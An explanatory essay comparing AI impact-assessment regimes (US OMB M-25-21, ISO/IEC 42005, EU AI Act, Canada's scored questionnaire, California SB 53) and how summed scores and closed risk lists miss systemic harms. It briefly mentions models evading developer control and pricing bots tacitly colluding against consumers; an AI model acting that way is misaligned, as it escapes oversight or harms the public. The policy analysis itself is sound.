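The Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 to US federal agencies in April 2025. It replaced a memorandum from 2024, M-24-10, which Irigoyen and colleagues describe and which sorted risky systems into "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". The new memorandum has one category, *high-impact AI*. A system belongs in it if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on matters such as:

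- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to housing, education, credit, jobs or government services;
- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets, including classified information.

The agency must complete an impact assessment before it uses such a system and update it periodically. In the assessment, the agency states the system's purpose and expected benefit, judges whether the data and the model are good enough, and describes the potential effects on the public's privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. It also analyses costs and schedules the next review. Someone in the agency who did not develop the system reviews the assessment, and a responsible official signs to accept the remaining risk. The memorandum sets no points or bands.

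The signature is probably the most useful part for accountability, because it records who judged the risk acceptable. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular use, with written reasons, if meeting it would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct the agency's work.

The effects that trigger an assessment also don't fully match those it focuses on. A system can count as high-impact because of its effects on a power grid, yet the required account of effects on the public concentrates on privacy and civil rights. An agency would have to address the grid mainly through testing and monitoring, which the memorandum also requires, or choose to add it to the assessment.

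### What the lists have in common

| Instrument | Dimensions named | Society-wide harm | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Benefits and harms to individuals, groups and society; examples include discrimination, environmental damage and job losses | Yes, as effects on society | No separate clause |
| Article 27 | Fundamental rights of affected people and groups | Only as harm to those people | No heading |
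| HUDERIA | Human rights, democracy, rule of law | Yes, as damage to democracy or the rule of law | No heading; scale, scope and reversibility capture it for listed harms |
| M-25-21 | Privacy, civil rights, civil liberties; also costs | Partly, in the test for which systems are high-impact | No heading |

Every row includes discrimination and other harms to individuals. Assessors always start from a purpose and a use. Only the ISO standard and HUDERIA clearly include society-wide harm, and none of the assessments has a separate heading for catastrophic harm. An assessor could still record a catastrophe as an extreme case of harm to health, life or democracy, but nothing would prompt them to think of one. The AI Act deals with very large harms mainly through separate duties on the providers of the most capable models.

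Researchers have compared and combined such lists since Stahl's review, though less systematically. Bogucka and colleagues merged the AI Act, a voluntary US framework from the standards agency NIST and an earlier ISO standard into one template, with help from 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts. They filled it in for a real AI companion for office meetings. Another 13 people judged the result more complete and broader than a report with the typical older structure. Their ratings suggest that a longer template looks better to readers, but the researchers didn't test whether anyone found a harm that the older form would have missed.

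The newer overview by Irigoyen and colleagues covers laws, standards and research methods up to 2026. They conclude that many approaches remain theoretical or tied to one field, and that research often treats individual risks in isolation. Adding headings to an assessment form would help with only some of these problems, because some risks have little to do with any one system.

### When every system passes

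The *unit of assessment* is what an assessment is about, which for these instruments is normally one AI system in one use. This suits most of the harms on their lists, such as an unfair ranking or a leak of medical records, because they usually come from a particular system, but it suits systemic risk less well.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) identifies 17 risks that arise when AI systems affect one another. One, "lack of system-level safety", is that individually safe systems may behave unsafely together. The paper draws on the computer scientist John Rushby, who distinguishes two ways this can happen: the parts interact in a way nobody expected, or they interact as expected but one of them does something surprising.

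One scenario is set in a future electricity market where many companies use AI bots that read news and weather forecasts and trade power automatically. A favourable forecast leads a few bots to buy, and the price rises slightly. Other bots, designed to follow trends, notice the rise and buy as well. Trade media then report that prices are climbing, which the first bots treat as more good news. The price climbs further and further above the cost of generating electricity, then falls suddenly when a power station fails, the weather changes or some traders sell to take their profits.

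Darius and colleagues don't put the bots through an impact assessment, but suppose each company completes one using a form modelled on the ISO standard. Its bot handles no personal data, treats no group unfairly and has a spending limit. The company also estimates the bot's effect on prices. For every €1 rise in the price, the bot buys another 10 megawatt-hours, and each megawatt-hour bought raises the price by a tenth of a cent. One bot therefore adds one cent to a €1 rise, which the assessor correctly rates as "negligible".

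With *n* identical bots, a €1 rise leads to a further rise of *n* × €0.01 in the next round, and the bots react to that rise too. If *k* is *n* × 0.01, the successive rises in euros are 1, *k*, *k*² and so on. They add up to 1 / (1 − *k*) euros if *k* is below 1, but they don't shrink if *k* is 1 or more.

| Bots in the market | Further rise after a €1 rise | Total rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €0.01 | About €1.01 |
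| 50 | €0.50 | €2 |
| 90 | €0.90 | €10 |
| 120 | €1.20 | Grows every round; about €32 after ten further rounds |

These numbers are invented and the model is crude. In a real market, bots run out of money, and some traders bet against the trend. Darius and colleagues include such traders in a later version of their scenario. If 30 bots that sell on a rise joined the 120 that buy, *k* would fall from 1.2 to 0.9 and the runaway would stop. If those 30 later left, the danger would return even though the remaining bots had not changed, so the companies running them would have no reason to reopen their assessments.

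Better wording on the form would help only a little. In the example of forty cities with one housing supplier, each city could at least ask the supplier how many others it serves. A trading company can't easily find out how its competitors' bots work, because competitors keep their strategies secret. Even if it found out, it couldn't do much, because switching off its own bot would only lower *k* from 1.20 to 1.19.

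Darius and colleagues say that their scenarios are exploratory and that mature bots wouldn't follow prices blindly for ever, but they argue that even a short phase of imitation can do damage. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered in well under an hour, and a study that found herding in energy markets during crises. This is decent evidence that traders herd and that automated markets can fall very fast. The further step, from a price crash to a threat to the electricity supply itself, relies more on argument than on evidence, and grid operators keep reserves for sudden shortfalls.

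Experiments support the more general point. Darius and colleagues cite work by Erisken and colleagues, who could not predict how a group of language models would behave by combining the results of testing each model alone. In a simulation by Piatti and colleagues, language models had to share a resource without exhausting it. Of fifteen models, only the most advanced sometimes succeeded, and the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Those models date from 2024 and newer ones may well do better, but testing one model alone would not show whether a group of them could sustain the resource.

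The bots could also harm consumers without a crash. If one bot raises its price and a rival's bot learns that matching the increase earns more than undercutting it, prices can climb without any agreement between the companies. A study of AI pricing at electric-car charging stations, which Darius and colleagues also cite, found moderate signs of this in a simulation. Each bot would be following its owner's instruction to earn more.

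Their other main scenario is less of a problem for single-system assessment. A welfare agency's biased software wrongly labels a claimant "high risk", other agencies' systems adopt the label, and their agreement makes it look true. A careful assessment of the welfare agency's software could catch the bias, whereas in the electricity market no individual bot is faulty.

### Assessing a whole sector

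An impact assessment can cover a larger unit than a single AI system. For example, an energy regulator could assess automated trading as a whole, simulate the trading bots together and require exchanges to halt trading when prices move too fast.

The Leopold matrix, a table for assessing environmental impacts, has no cell for effects that two projects produce together, but later environmental rules partly filled that gap. A 2001 EU directive requires authorities to assess the environmental effects of certain plans and programmes, in fields such as energy and transport, before adopting them. EU rules on individual projects also require developers to consider a project's effects together with those of other existing or approved projects. A road planner can look up which other roads have permission, but a company with a trading bot has no comparable register of its competitors' strategies.

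None of the AI instruments described here requires an assessment of a whole sector. Under Article 27, each deployer assesses its own use. The article probably wouldn't cover the trading bots, because their owners are mostly private companies that don't provide a public service. It also excludes one area of high-risk systems, critical infrastructure, which includes safety components in the electricity supply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 27*). M-25-21 requires an assessment for each high-impact use. Organisations following the ISO standard choose their own scope, so an industry association could assess a whole market. A government could likewise apply HUDERIA to a national programme.

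Some of the information needed for a wider assessment will exist anyway. US agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, and market surveillance authorities in the EU will receive the results of fundamental rights assessments. An official who compared forty of these assessments might notice that they all named the same supplier, but Article 27 doesn't require anyone to compare them.

The closest existing duties come from industry-specific laws. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks and insurers to consider whether they rely too heavily on one technology supplier, and European supervisors oversee the suppliers that matter most to the financial sector as a whole. EU energy market rules require companies that trade by algorithm to notify the regulator and to have controls on their systems. A regulator therefore has a fair chance of knowing who runs the algorithms,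 which a single company does not, but it would still have to assess how they behave together.

Who could carry out a wider assessment depends on who controls the systems. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations for AI agents, which are systems that plan and act in several steps. In the simplest, one organisation runs all the agents and can assess them together. In the second, several organisations use a shared platform with common rules, as on an electricity exchange. The platform's operator can test combinations of agents and exclude dangerous ones, but individual participants cannot. In the third, agents interact with unfamiliar agents on the open internet, and nobody is in charge. Reid and colleagues find that the available controls move further from the individual organisation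 at each step, and that no existing actor is responsible for some of the risks.

A sector-wide assessment would handle the electricity example fairly well, because the exchange and the regulator can see all the trades. But the assessors would have to decide where the sector ends. Part of the price spiral runs through news sites, which an energy regulator doesn't supervise and might not think to include. The assessors would also have to repeat the assessment as companies join and leave, since a market that was stable with 90 bots may not be stable with 120.

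## What can a total score hide?

The score from Canada's federal questionnaire decides how much checking an automated system gets, so it matters what addition does to the answers.

### How Canada scores a system

Canadian federal departments must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put an automated decision system into use. Officials answer 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation (the steps a department takes to reduce the risk), according to *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the official explanation from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which runs the assessment. In the source code that the Government of Canada publishes, each scored answer has a weight. For example, "Yes" might be worth 3 points and "No" none.

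The points from the risk questions add up to a "raw impact score". The questions fall into six areas, and the maximum score for each area has changed since the previous version of the questionnaire.

| Area | Typical matters | Maximum now | Previous maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Public scrutiny, new legal authority | 22 | 27 |
| System | Who developed it, what it can do | 17 | 0 |
| Algorithm | Secrecy, whether anyone can explain the results | 15 | 6 |
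| Decision | Benefits, licences, immigration and so on | 8 | 7 |
| Impact | Rights, dignity, health, income, environment, reversibility | 52 | 42 |
| Data | Personal information, number of sources, security | 55 | 44 |
| Total | | 169 | 126 |

The level, from I to IV, depends on the score as a percentage of the maximum. A score of up to 25% is Level I ("little to no impact"), 26% to 50% is Level II ("moderate"), 51% to 75% is Level III ("high"), and above 75% is Level IV ("very high").

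The mitigation questions are scored separately, out of 77 points. A department that scores at least 80%, which takes 62 points, may deduct 15% from its raw impact score. A department with a lower score gets no deduction.

The questionnaire has grown. An early version, which the government keeps online as *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, had about 57 questions. A later version, reposted by the ADR Association, had 48 questions on risk and 33 on mitigation, and the version with a maximum of 126 points had 51 and 34. Kaye (2024) reports in *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* that the responsible team sets each question's points by judging how much it matters compared with the others.

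Some of the newer questions cover harms that the five-heading housing form missed. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes one on whether malicious actors might exploit the system, for example through fraud, and another on whether staff could still do the work if the system were unavailable for a long time. These two questions might well have led the housing officer to think of the consultants who sell winning phrases and the supplier that goes out of business.

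But each addition reduces the weight of the existing answers. An answer worth 4 points fell from 3.2% of the old maximum score to 2.4% of the new one.

### One published assessment

Departments publish their completed questionnaires, so anyone can see how the total score was added up. One of these, Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, concerns employment insurance. Officers have to recalculate a benefit when new information about a claim arrives, which happens about 300,000 times a year. The department trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the cases with a predicted result of "no change" and give officers the rest.

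The project scored 30 points out of 126, or 23.8%, which put it in Level I. At that level, the department did not have to get an outside review or notify claimants, and the system could make decisions without direct human involvement.

Of the 30 points, 18 came from the data area and only 9 from the impact area. Using data from several sources added 4 points, as did connecting to other IT systems. "Little to no impact" on people's health added 1 point, and "moderate impact" would have added 2, judging from another assessment made with the same version. So under that version, using several data sources raised the score four times as much as moving from "little to no" to "moderate" impact on health would have.

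The total also hides some weak answers that are visible in the full file. The department reported that the system connects to other IT systems, but it also claimed a mitigation point for using the information in a closed system with no connections to any other. These answers seem to contradict each other, yet both went into the sums. To explain why the effect on rights would be small, the department repeated a paragraph about reducing the backlog, and it used the same paragraph again for dignity and privacy.

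Employment and Social Development Canada had used an older version of the questionnaire for a closely related project, also a model for sorting recalculations. Officials estimated that a claimant whom this model wrongly classed as "no change" would typically lose $300. The project scored 27 points, fewer than the other, yet it was placed in a higher level, Level II, and needed both a peer review and a public notice. Some answers differ between the two files, but a lower total can only produce a higher level if the maximum or the bands changed as well. Totals from different years therefore can't be compared on their own.

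### Extreme harm at Level II

A system can count as "moderate" even when its decisions are recorded as irreversible and as doing very great harm to people's rights, health and income. Suppose such a system gets every available point for project, decision and impact, and none for system, algorithm or data. Its total is 22 + 8 + 52 = 82 out of 169, or 48.5%, which is Level II.

The case is constructed, and its answers probably don't fit together exactly. In the published assessments, three data questions each added a point even when the department had collected and controlled all the data itself. If that still holds, the lowest possible total for such a system is 85, or 50.3%, on the border with Level III. The total could also be lower, because 8 points for the decision area seem to require ticking every category from benefits to law enforcement, and a real system would usually fit one or two.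 With one category and the three data points, the total is 22 + 1 + 52 + 3 = 78, or 46.2%. At the old weights, using personal information about the people concerned would add 6 more, for 49.7%. A few points for a secret algorithm would then push the system into Level III, so it would stay at Level II only if it were otherwise unremarkable.

The employment insurance file allows a second test with less guesswork, because its weights are known. It has 21 points outside the impact area. If the department had kept those and scored the maximum of 42 on impact, the total would have been 63 out of 126, which is exactly 50% and still Level II. An honest official would then also have changed the "No" answer on whether the stakes were very high. That change would probably have raised the project to Level III, but it would still have been far from Level IV.

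In the current version, a project needs about 15 points from the data questions to reach Level IV, however much harm its decisions could do, because the other five areas total 114 points (67.5%) and Level IV starts at about 129. The data area alone can yield 55 points (32.5%), so a harmless system with untidy data can end up at the same level as a dangerous one with clean data.

The deduction can hide more. A raw score of 90 is 53.3% and belongs in Level III, but 15% less is 76.5, or 45.3%, which is Level II. The same happens to every raw score from 86 to 99. (The Secretariat's explanation implies that officials read the level from the reduced score, though it doesn't quite state this.)

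The deduction applies to the whole total, regardless of which risks the mitigation addresses. Good records of who changed the software reduce the points for environmental damage as much as the points for privacy. Consultation makes up only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department could consult nobody and still get the full deduction from the other 67.

Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how much one mitigation point can change a score. The department assessed an AI assistant for staff who work through a backlog of pay problems. The project's raw score was 54. It earned 37 of the 46 mitigation points then available, just above the 36.8 needed for a reduction, so its score fell to 46. With one point fewer, it would have stayed at 54. Both scores are in Level II, but a project nearer a border could change level depending on whether it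 had one logging procedure.

### When officials don't know the answer

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells officials, "If the answer to a question is unknown, select the lowest score option". On the risk questions, not knowing the answer therefore lowers the score. An official who doesn't know whether fraudsters could exploit the system should answer "No", and so would a colleague who had tested the system and found no way to exploit it. Both answers earn the same points, and only the written explanations, if there are any, would distinguish them.

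The same rule is lenient about dangers but cautious on the mitigation questions. An official who isn't sure whether the system records its decisions gets no credit for records.

Suppose a department can answer enough questions to reach 80 points, and the questions it can't answer are worth up to 12 more. The true score is between 80 and 92, or between 47.3% and 54.4%, so the project could belong in Level II or Level III. Under the rule, the department reports 80 and Level II. It could instead report both ends of the range and follow the stricter requirements until it can answer the remaining questions. This would lead to some unnecessary reviews, but it would also give departments a reason to find the missing answers.

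The rule matters most for unfamiliar systems, because these tend to have the most unknowns. The 2025 wording softens it a little by letting officials answer "Unsure" on two important questions, whether the data represent the people concerned and whether the data contain biases. Officials who choose this answer must explain why. Departments also complete the questionnaire twice, at the start of the design work and again before the system goes into use, when they should know more.

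Outside reviewers can correct mistakes too. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), they start by checking the answers against the evidence to confirm the level. But peer review is required only from Level II up, so if unknown answers keep a project in Level I, no reviewer has to check its answers.

### Sums, maxima and vetoes

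Most of these problems come from adding, and any tool that adds will share them. A weighted sum has the form

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each *x* is the rating on one dimension and each *w* is the weight of that dimension. Low ratings can always compensate for a high one, because only the total counts. The maximum, which the city in the housing example could use instead, is M = max(x₁, …, xₙ).

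Suppose assessors rate two projects from 0 to 4 on each of ten equally weighted dimensions. The first could kill people but is otherwise harmless, and the second is slightly harmful on every dimension.

| Project | Ratings | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal but otherwise harmless | One 4, nine 0s | 4 out of 40 | 4 |
| Slightly bad throughout | Ten 1s | 10 out of 40 | 1 |

The second project ranks first when the assessors add the ratings, but the lethal one does when they use only the highest rating. Other rules fall between these two, such as squaring the ratings before adding them. The lethal project then gets 16 and the other gets 10, so even this mild change to the sum reverses the order.

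The headline result in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) is the highest risk level that assessors assigned anywhere in the assessment. The report card sorts the scenarios by six kinds of systemic risk, including the failure of critical infrastructure and the breakdown of government, so a reader can see where that rating came from.

A maximum hides information too, because ten severe harms give the same result as one. It also produces more alarms. If an overcautious assessor has a 5% chance of mistakenly giving each dimension the top rating, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, with ten dimensions and 79% with thirty. Lengthening a list to catch more risks therefore has a drawback under either method, since each added dimension dilutes the others in a sum or makes a false alarm more likely with a maximum.

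A *veto threshold* combines the two. The authority adds up the points but assigns a project to the highest level if any single rating exceeds a set limit, whatever the total. The "red flags" in the Battelle system for assessing dams served part of this purpose. A veto threshold still puts more projects at the highest level than a sum alone, though the authority can limit the number by setting the threshold high.

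Weights are a separate difficulty because somebody has to choose them, and even equal weights are a choice. *AURA* (2025), a framework for scoring what AI agents do, has an option that gives every dimension a weight of 1, divided evenly among the contexts in which it applies. If privacy applies in five contexts and safety in one, a serious privacy failure in a single context counts for a fifth as much as an equally serious safety failure. *AURA*'s dimensions come from a comparison of eleven existing frameworks, all of which include accountability and ten of which include fairness. A harm missing from all eleven would in effect have a weight of zero.

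The best argument for adding up scores is that it lets assessors replace one hard judgement with many easy ones. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, propose 64 factors that an organisation can check, such as how sensitive its data is and how often it has had security incidents. Few people can say how likely an AI system is to discriminate, but most can find out whether anyone has tested it for bias. Murphy and Matthews admit that some factors overlap, but reply that small overlaps hardly affect an additive score. This is true because no single factor affects the score much. With 64 equally weighted factors, even a catastrophic one makes up only 1.6% of the maximum score.

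In *A global scale comparison of risk aggregation in AI assessment frameworks*, Schmitz, Mock and colleagues (2024) examined how frameworks from around the world combine risks across dimensions, and whether their guidance is meaningful and practicable. They point out that the dimensions often conflict. A very accurate system may reproduce unfairness in its training data, or be too complex for anyone to explain its results. If a system gains two points on accuracy and loses two on fairness, its total stays the same, although different people now bear the harm.

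### Ranking by likelihood and severity

Many organisations rate each risk with a *risk matrix*, a table with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a colour or a level, usually green for low, yellow for medium and red for high. In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox published a mathematical critique of these tables. The project management blog Eight to Late (2009) explains his critique in plain terms.

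Cox argues that a few broad cells can't separate very different risks. By his estimate, a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. He also argues that a matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. An invented example with two bands on each axis shows how. Likelihood is "high" from 50% a year, and a loss is "high" from €5 million.

| Risk | Likelihood per year | Loss if it happens | Rating | Average yearly loss |
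|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent small errors | 70% | €1 million | Medium | €0.7 million |
| Occasional larger failure | 40% | €4 million | Low | €1.6 million |
| Rare major failure | 10% | €7 million | Medium | €0.7 million |

The risk with the lowest rating has the largest average loss, more than twice that of either of the others. A manager who followed the matrix would deal with it last, and would do better by choosing the order at random. In this example the likelihood falls as the loss rises, and Cox called matrices "worse than useless" for such cases. Eight to Late notes that such cases are quite common, since many organisations face both frequent small problems and rare large ones.

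Most real matrices have more than two bands, and average loss isn't the only thing that matters. A city might reasonably worry more about a rare €7 million failure that would bankrupt it than about a larger average loss spread over many years. Narrower bands also help, as do scales on which each band is several times as high as the one below. The UK's National Risk Register uses such a scale for likelihood, with each band five times the previous one. Cox's results show that matrices can rank risks wrongly, but evidence from practice is needed to establish how often organisations make worse decisions because of them.

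*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems and recommends replacing risk matrices with fully quantitative methods. One of these problems applies equally to questionnaires such as Canada's. The numbers on an *ordinal scale* give the order of the answers but not the distances between them. "Moderate" is worse than "little", and "very high" is worse than "high", but we don't know that the two steps are equal.

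Adding ratings treats the steps between grades as equal, even if they aren't, and this can change which project scores higher. Suppose one project has ratings of 4, 1 and 1 and another has 3, 2 and 2. The second has the higher total, 7 against 6. If the authority had numbered the same four grades 1, 2, 4 and 8, the first would lead by 10 to 8, even though the assessors' judgements were the same. Comparing projects by their highest rating avoids this problem if all the dimensions share the same scale, because renumbering the grades this way doesn't change their order.

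Quantitative methods avoid this problem, but they need probabilities. For a new kind of harm, there may be no data to estimate them from, and guessing them is no better than guessing grades.

### Harms in combination

Two moderate problems can together make a serious one. A housing system that sometimes ranks people wrongly is tolerable if applicants can appeal and get a quick answer, and a slow appeal is tolerable if mistakes are rare. But when mistakes are frequent and appeals are slow, families may spend a winter without a home. Adding the scores for the two problems doesn't account for the extra harm they cause together, and neither does taking the higher score.

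In Canada's questionnaire, "irreversible" adds the same number of points whether the harm is trivial or severe. Most people would think it matters far more when the harm is severe, which suggests multiplying. To allow for such cases, the authority would have to add terms for pairs of dimensions:

S = Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

Every pair then needs its own weight. Ten dimensions have 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs and 2¹⁰ − 10 − 1 = 1,013 combinations of two or more. Canada's 65 risk questions have 2,080 pairs.

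At five minutes each, an assessor could consider 45 pairs in less than four hours, but 1,013 combinations would take about 84 hours. Most combinations would be irrelevant, so a sensible assessor would consider the pairs and look further only where something seemed worrying. That is feasible for a large project with a short list. But somebody has to think about what happens when two harms occur together, which is a search for risks that scoring can't replace.

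### What the Canadian score is for

Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the score sets the amount of scrutiny only for administrative decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines these, roughly, as decisions that may affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a benefit or a visa. A system that trades electricity or designs chemicals and doesn't support decisions about clients would not go through the questionnaire.

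The heavy weight on data is defensible for that purpose, because wrong, outdated or biased records plausibly cause many unfair decisions about benefits and visas, and officials can answer questions about data more reliably than questions about future harm. Whatever a project's score, departments must also consult their lawyers, test the system, monitor its results and give people a way to challenge a decision.

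The constructed cases are a fairer criticism of the Canadian tool than its failure to find catastrophes, because finding catastrophes is not its job and scoring cases like these is. A system with irreversible and very severe effects on claimants' rights needs the most scrutiny, but adding up its scores can place it in Level II. Level II requires only one outside expert, while Level IV requires at least two, and the published results for Level II allow decisions without direct human involvement. The public would also see "moderate impact" on the file.

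A veto threshold would fix this with little downside. For example, the government could place any project in Level IV if an official answers "very high impact" to a question about rights or health. None of the three published assessments described here has an impact rating above "moderate", so this rule would not have changed their levels.

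## How do the rules for the most capable AI models handle unlisted risks?

Canada's questionnaire covers government decisions about people. Other rules deal directly with large-scale harm and apply to the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. These rules differ widely in how far they cover unlisted harms. California's law counts a risk as "catastrophic" only if it involves a kind of model conduct that the law lists, while EU law defines systemic risk in general terms and requires companies to look for it. The companies also have their own safety policies, whose lists they can change at any time.

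### What EU law means by systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the AI Act sets three tests for a systemic risk. First, the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Second, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Third, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the model's developer to the companies that build products on it and their customers.

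"Society as a whole" is broad enough to cover almost any large harm. It could cover staff in public offices across Europe forgetting how to do their work without AI, even though the same loss fitted none of the five headings on the city's housing form.

Article 55 gives the provider of such a model four duties:

- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
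- record serious incidents and report them;
- protect the model and its hardware against attack.

The second duty has no list attached, so a provider can't defend omitting a harm by saying that it wasn't listed. The Act presumes that a model falls under these rules if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

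The first of the three tests excludes the most risks. Hacker and colleagues doubt that large-scale discrimination or "hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact) would pass it. Less advanced models produce both, so neither is clearly specific to the most advanced ones. They also object that the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of one model, whereas research on finance traces it to interactions between the parts of a system. The electricity-trading bots, for example, could all run on cheap, older models and together still drive the price out of control, but no provider of an advanced model would have to assess that risk.

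Under this wording, a risk could also stop being "systemic" in law just as many more people become able to cause it, because the most advanced models of 2025 will be ordinary by 2027.

The experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice on these duties defend a narrow reading. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they say they wrote for about 5 to 15 providers and warn that hundreds of models may soon exceed the computing threshold. A regulator can examine 15 companies closely, but probably not hundreds. Bengio and colleagues made a similar choice when they limited the 2026 edition of their report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. Narrowing the scope is reasonable if somebody else assesses the remaining risks, but it isn't clear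 that anyone does for the trading bots.

### How the Code of Practice finds risks

The Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Its Safety and Security chapter combines a fixed list of risks with an open search for others.

The fixed list has four "specified" risks, which every signatory must assess for every model:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
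- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

In the first draft, from November 2024, this list also included large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters had moved it to a set of risks that providers could choose to consider. In the final version, they replaced that optional set with a requirement to search for unlisted risks.

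Suppose a provider expects public offices across Europe to use its next model for casework, and an employee worries that officials will lose the ability to do that work themselves. The provider would handle this concern in three steps.

The provider first compiles a list of risks that could be systemic, starting from five types of harm: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter gives about a dozen examples, including major accidents, the concentration of power, and threats to democracy and animal welfare. Lost skills are not among them, but they fit under society as a whole. The provider must also consider past incidents, near misses and outside information such as research and forecasts.

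Next, it analyses the nature and sources of each risk. The chapter gives an explicitly non-exhaustive list of 37 possible sources, made up of 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies of a model and 13 other factors, such as the number of users and interactions with other AI systems. Pairing each source with each of the five types of harm would give the team 185 combinations to consider, much like a small Leopold matrix. The chapter doesn't require this, though it would take only a few days.

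In the last step, the provider decides which of the risks are systemic. The loss of skills would spread widely and be hard to reverse, and both count towards calling it systemic. But a systemic risk also has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and older models can do casework too. An honest provider could decide either way. If it decides the risk isn't systemic, it stops assessing that risk.

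If the provider decides that a risk is systemic, it writes scenarios of how the harm might occur, tests the model, estimates probability and severity, and judges whether the risk is acceptable. Providers must repeat this cycle until the level of risk is acceptable "across all identified risks", according to a guide to the Code by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The provider still treats a risk it found itself slightly differently from the four on the list.

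| Duty | Specified risks | Risks the provider finds |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk | Always | Only if the provider decides it is systemic |
| Write scenarios and test the model | Yes | Yes, after that decision |
| Set measurable levels of capability | Yes, including one that the model hasn't reached | Yes, unless such levels are unsuitable; then other criteria |
| Forecast when a model will pass the next level | Yes | Only if the provider has set levels |

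The difference in the third row is sensible because a laboratory can test whether a model helps a novice make a toxin, but it has no equivalent test for whether a civil service will lose its skills over ten years. The first row matters more because, under it, the provider decides whether the rest of the table applies.

The chapter also requires open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour instead of working through set questions. Few provisions in legal instruments for AI require a search without a list. But the chapter requires this testing as part of analysing each risk the provider has already identified, so the search starts from known risks. Someone testing a model's hacking skills might still find an unrelated danger, which the provider would then have to add to its list.

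A missed risk can also reduce later scrutiny. For a given risk, a provider may treat a new model as "similarly safe" to an older one if the new model's benchmark scores are no higher and the provider knows of no relevant differences and foresees no materially different scenario. The provider then does not have to give independent evaluators free access to the new model for that risk after release. A provider that foresees less therefore meets the last condition more easily, which leaves fewer outsiders able to correct it.

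Some provisions, however, can help signatories account for unlisted risks. Signatories must judge the overall systemic risk as well as each risk separately. They must also update their report to the Commission's AI Office when a serious incident undermines it, and normally every six months for their most capable models. They can therefore add a harm that nobody foresaw once it has begun to appear.

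Outsiders can learn only some of what providers find through the open search. Signatories describe their search in a Model Report, which the AI Office receives in almost complete form, but they publish summaries only "as necessary". The AI Office is therefore the only body that could compare signatories' searches and ask why one company found a risk that the others missed. The drafters doubted that it had the staff for this. In their 2025 statement, they wrote that it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier of AI development", and they recommended a foresight unit and a review of the chapter about every two years.

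### California's closed definition

SB 53, the California law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and by what the model does. The harm must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage to or loss of property, from a single incident. The risk must be foreseeable and material, the model must contribute materially to the harm, and it must do so in one of these ways:

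- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

Companies that develop the largest models and have yearly revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce these risks. They also publish summaries of their assessments before they release a new model. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

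The law's definition covers many new pathways to harm because it describes what a model does without specifying how. For example, a developer has to consider a cyberattack even if it uses a technique that nobody has seen before. But the definition excludes harm from any conduct that is not on its list, however large the harm is. If the electricity bots caused a crash that cost $3 billion while their owners supervised them and every trade was legal, the crash would not count as a catastrophic risk under the law. If a model gave 40 hospitals slightly wrong advice on doses and 200 patients died over a year, the deaths would fall outside the definition for two reasons. They would not come from a single incident, and bad advice on doses is not on the list.

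From 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions of frontier models and covered developers. This review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk or its list of risks, so the legislature would have to change that definition on its own initiative.

California's approach leaves these gaps, but it gives companies a duty they can hardly misunderstand. A court can establish whether a developer's framework deals with cyberattacks much more easily than it can decide whether the developer thought hard enough about society as a whole.

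### What happened when platforms had an open duty

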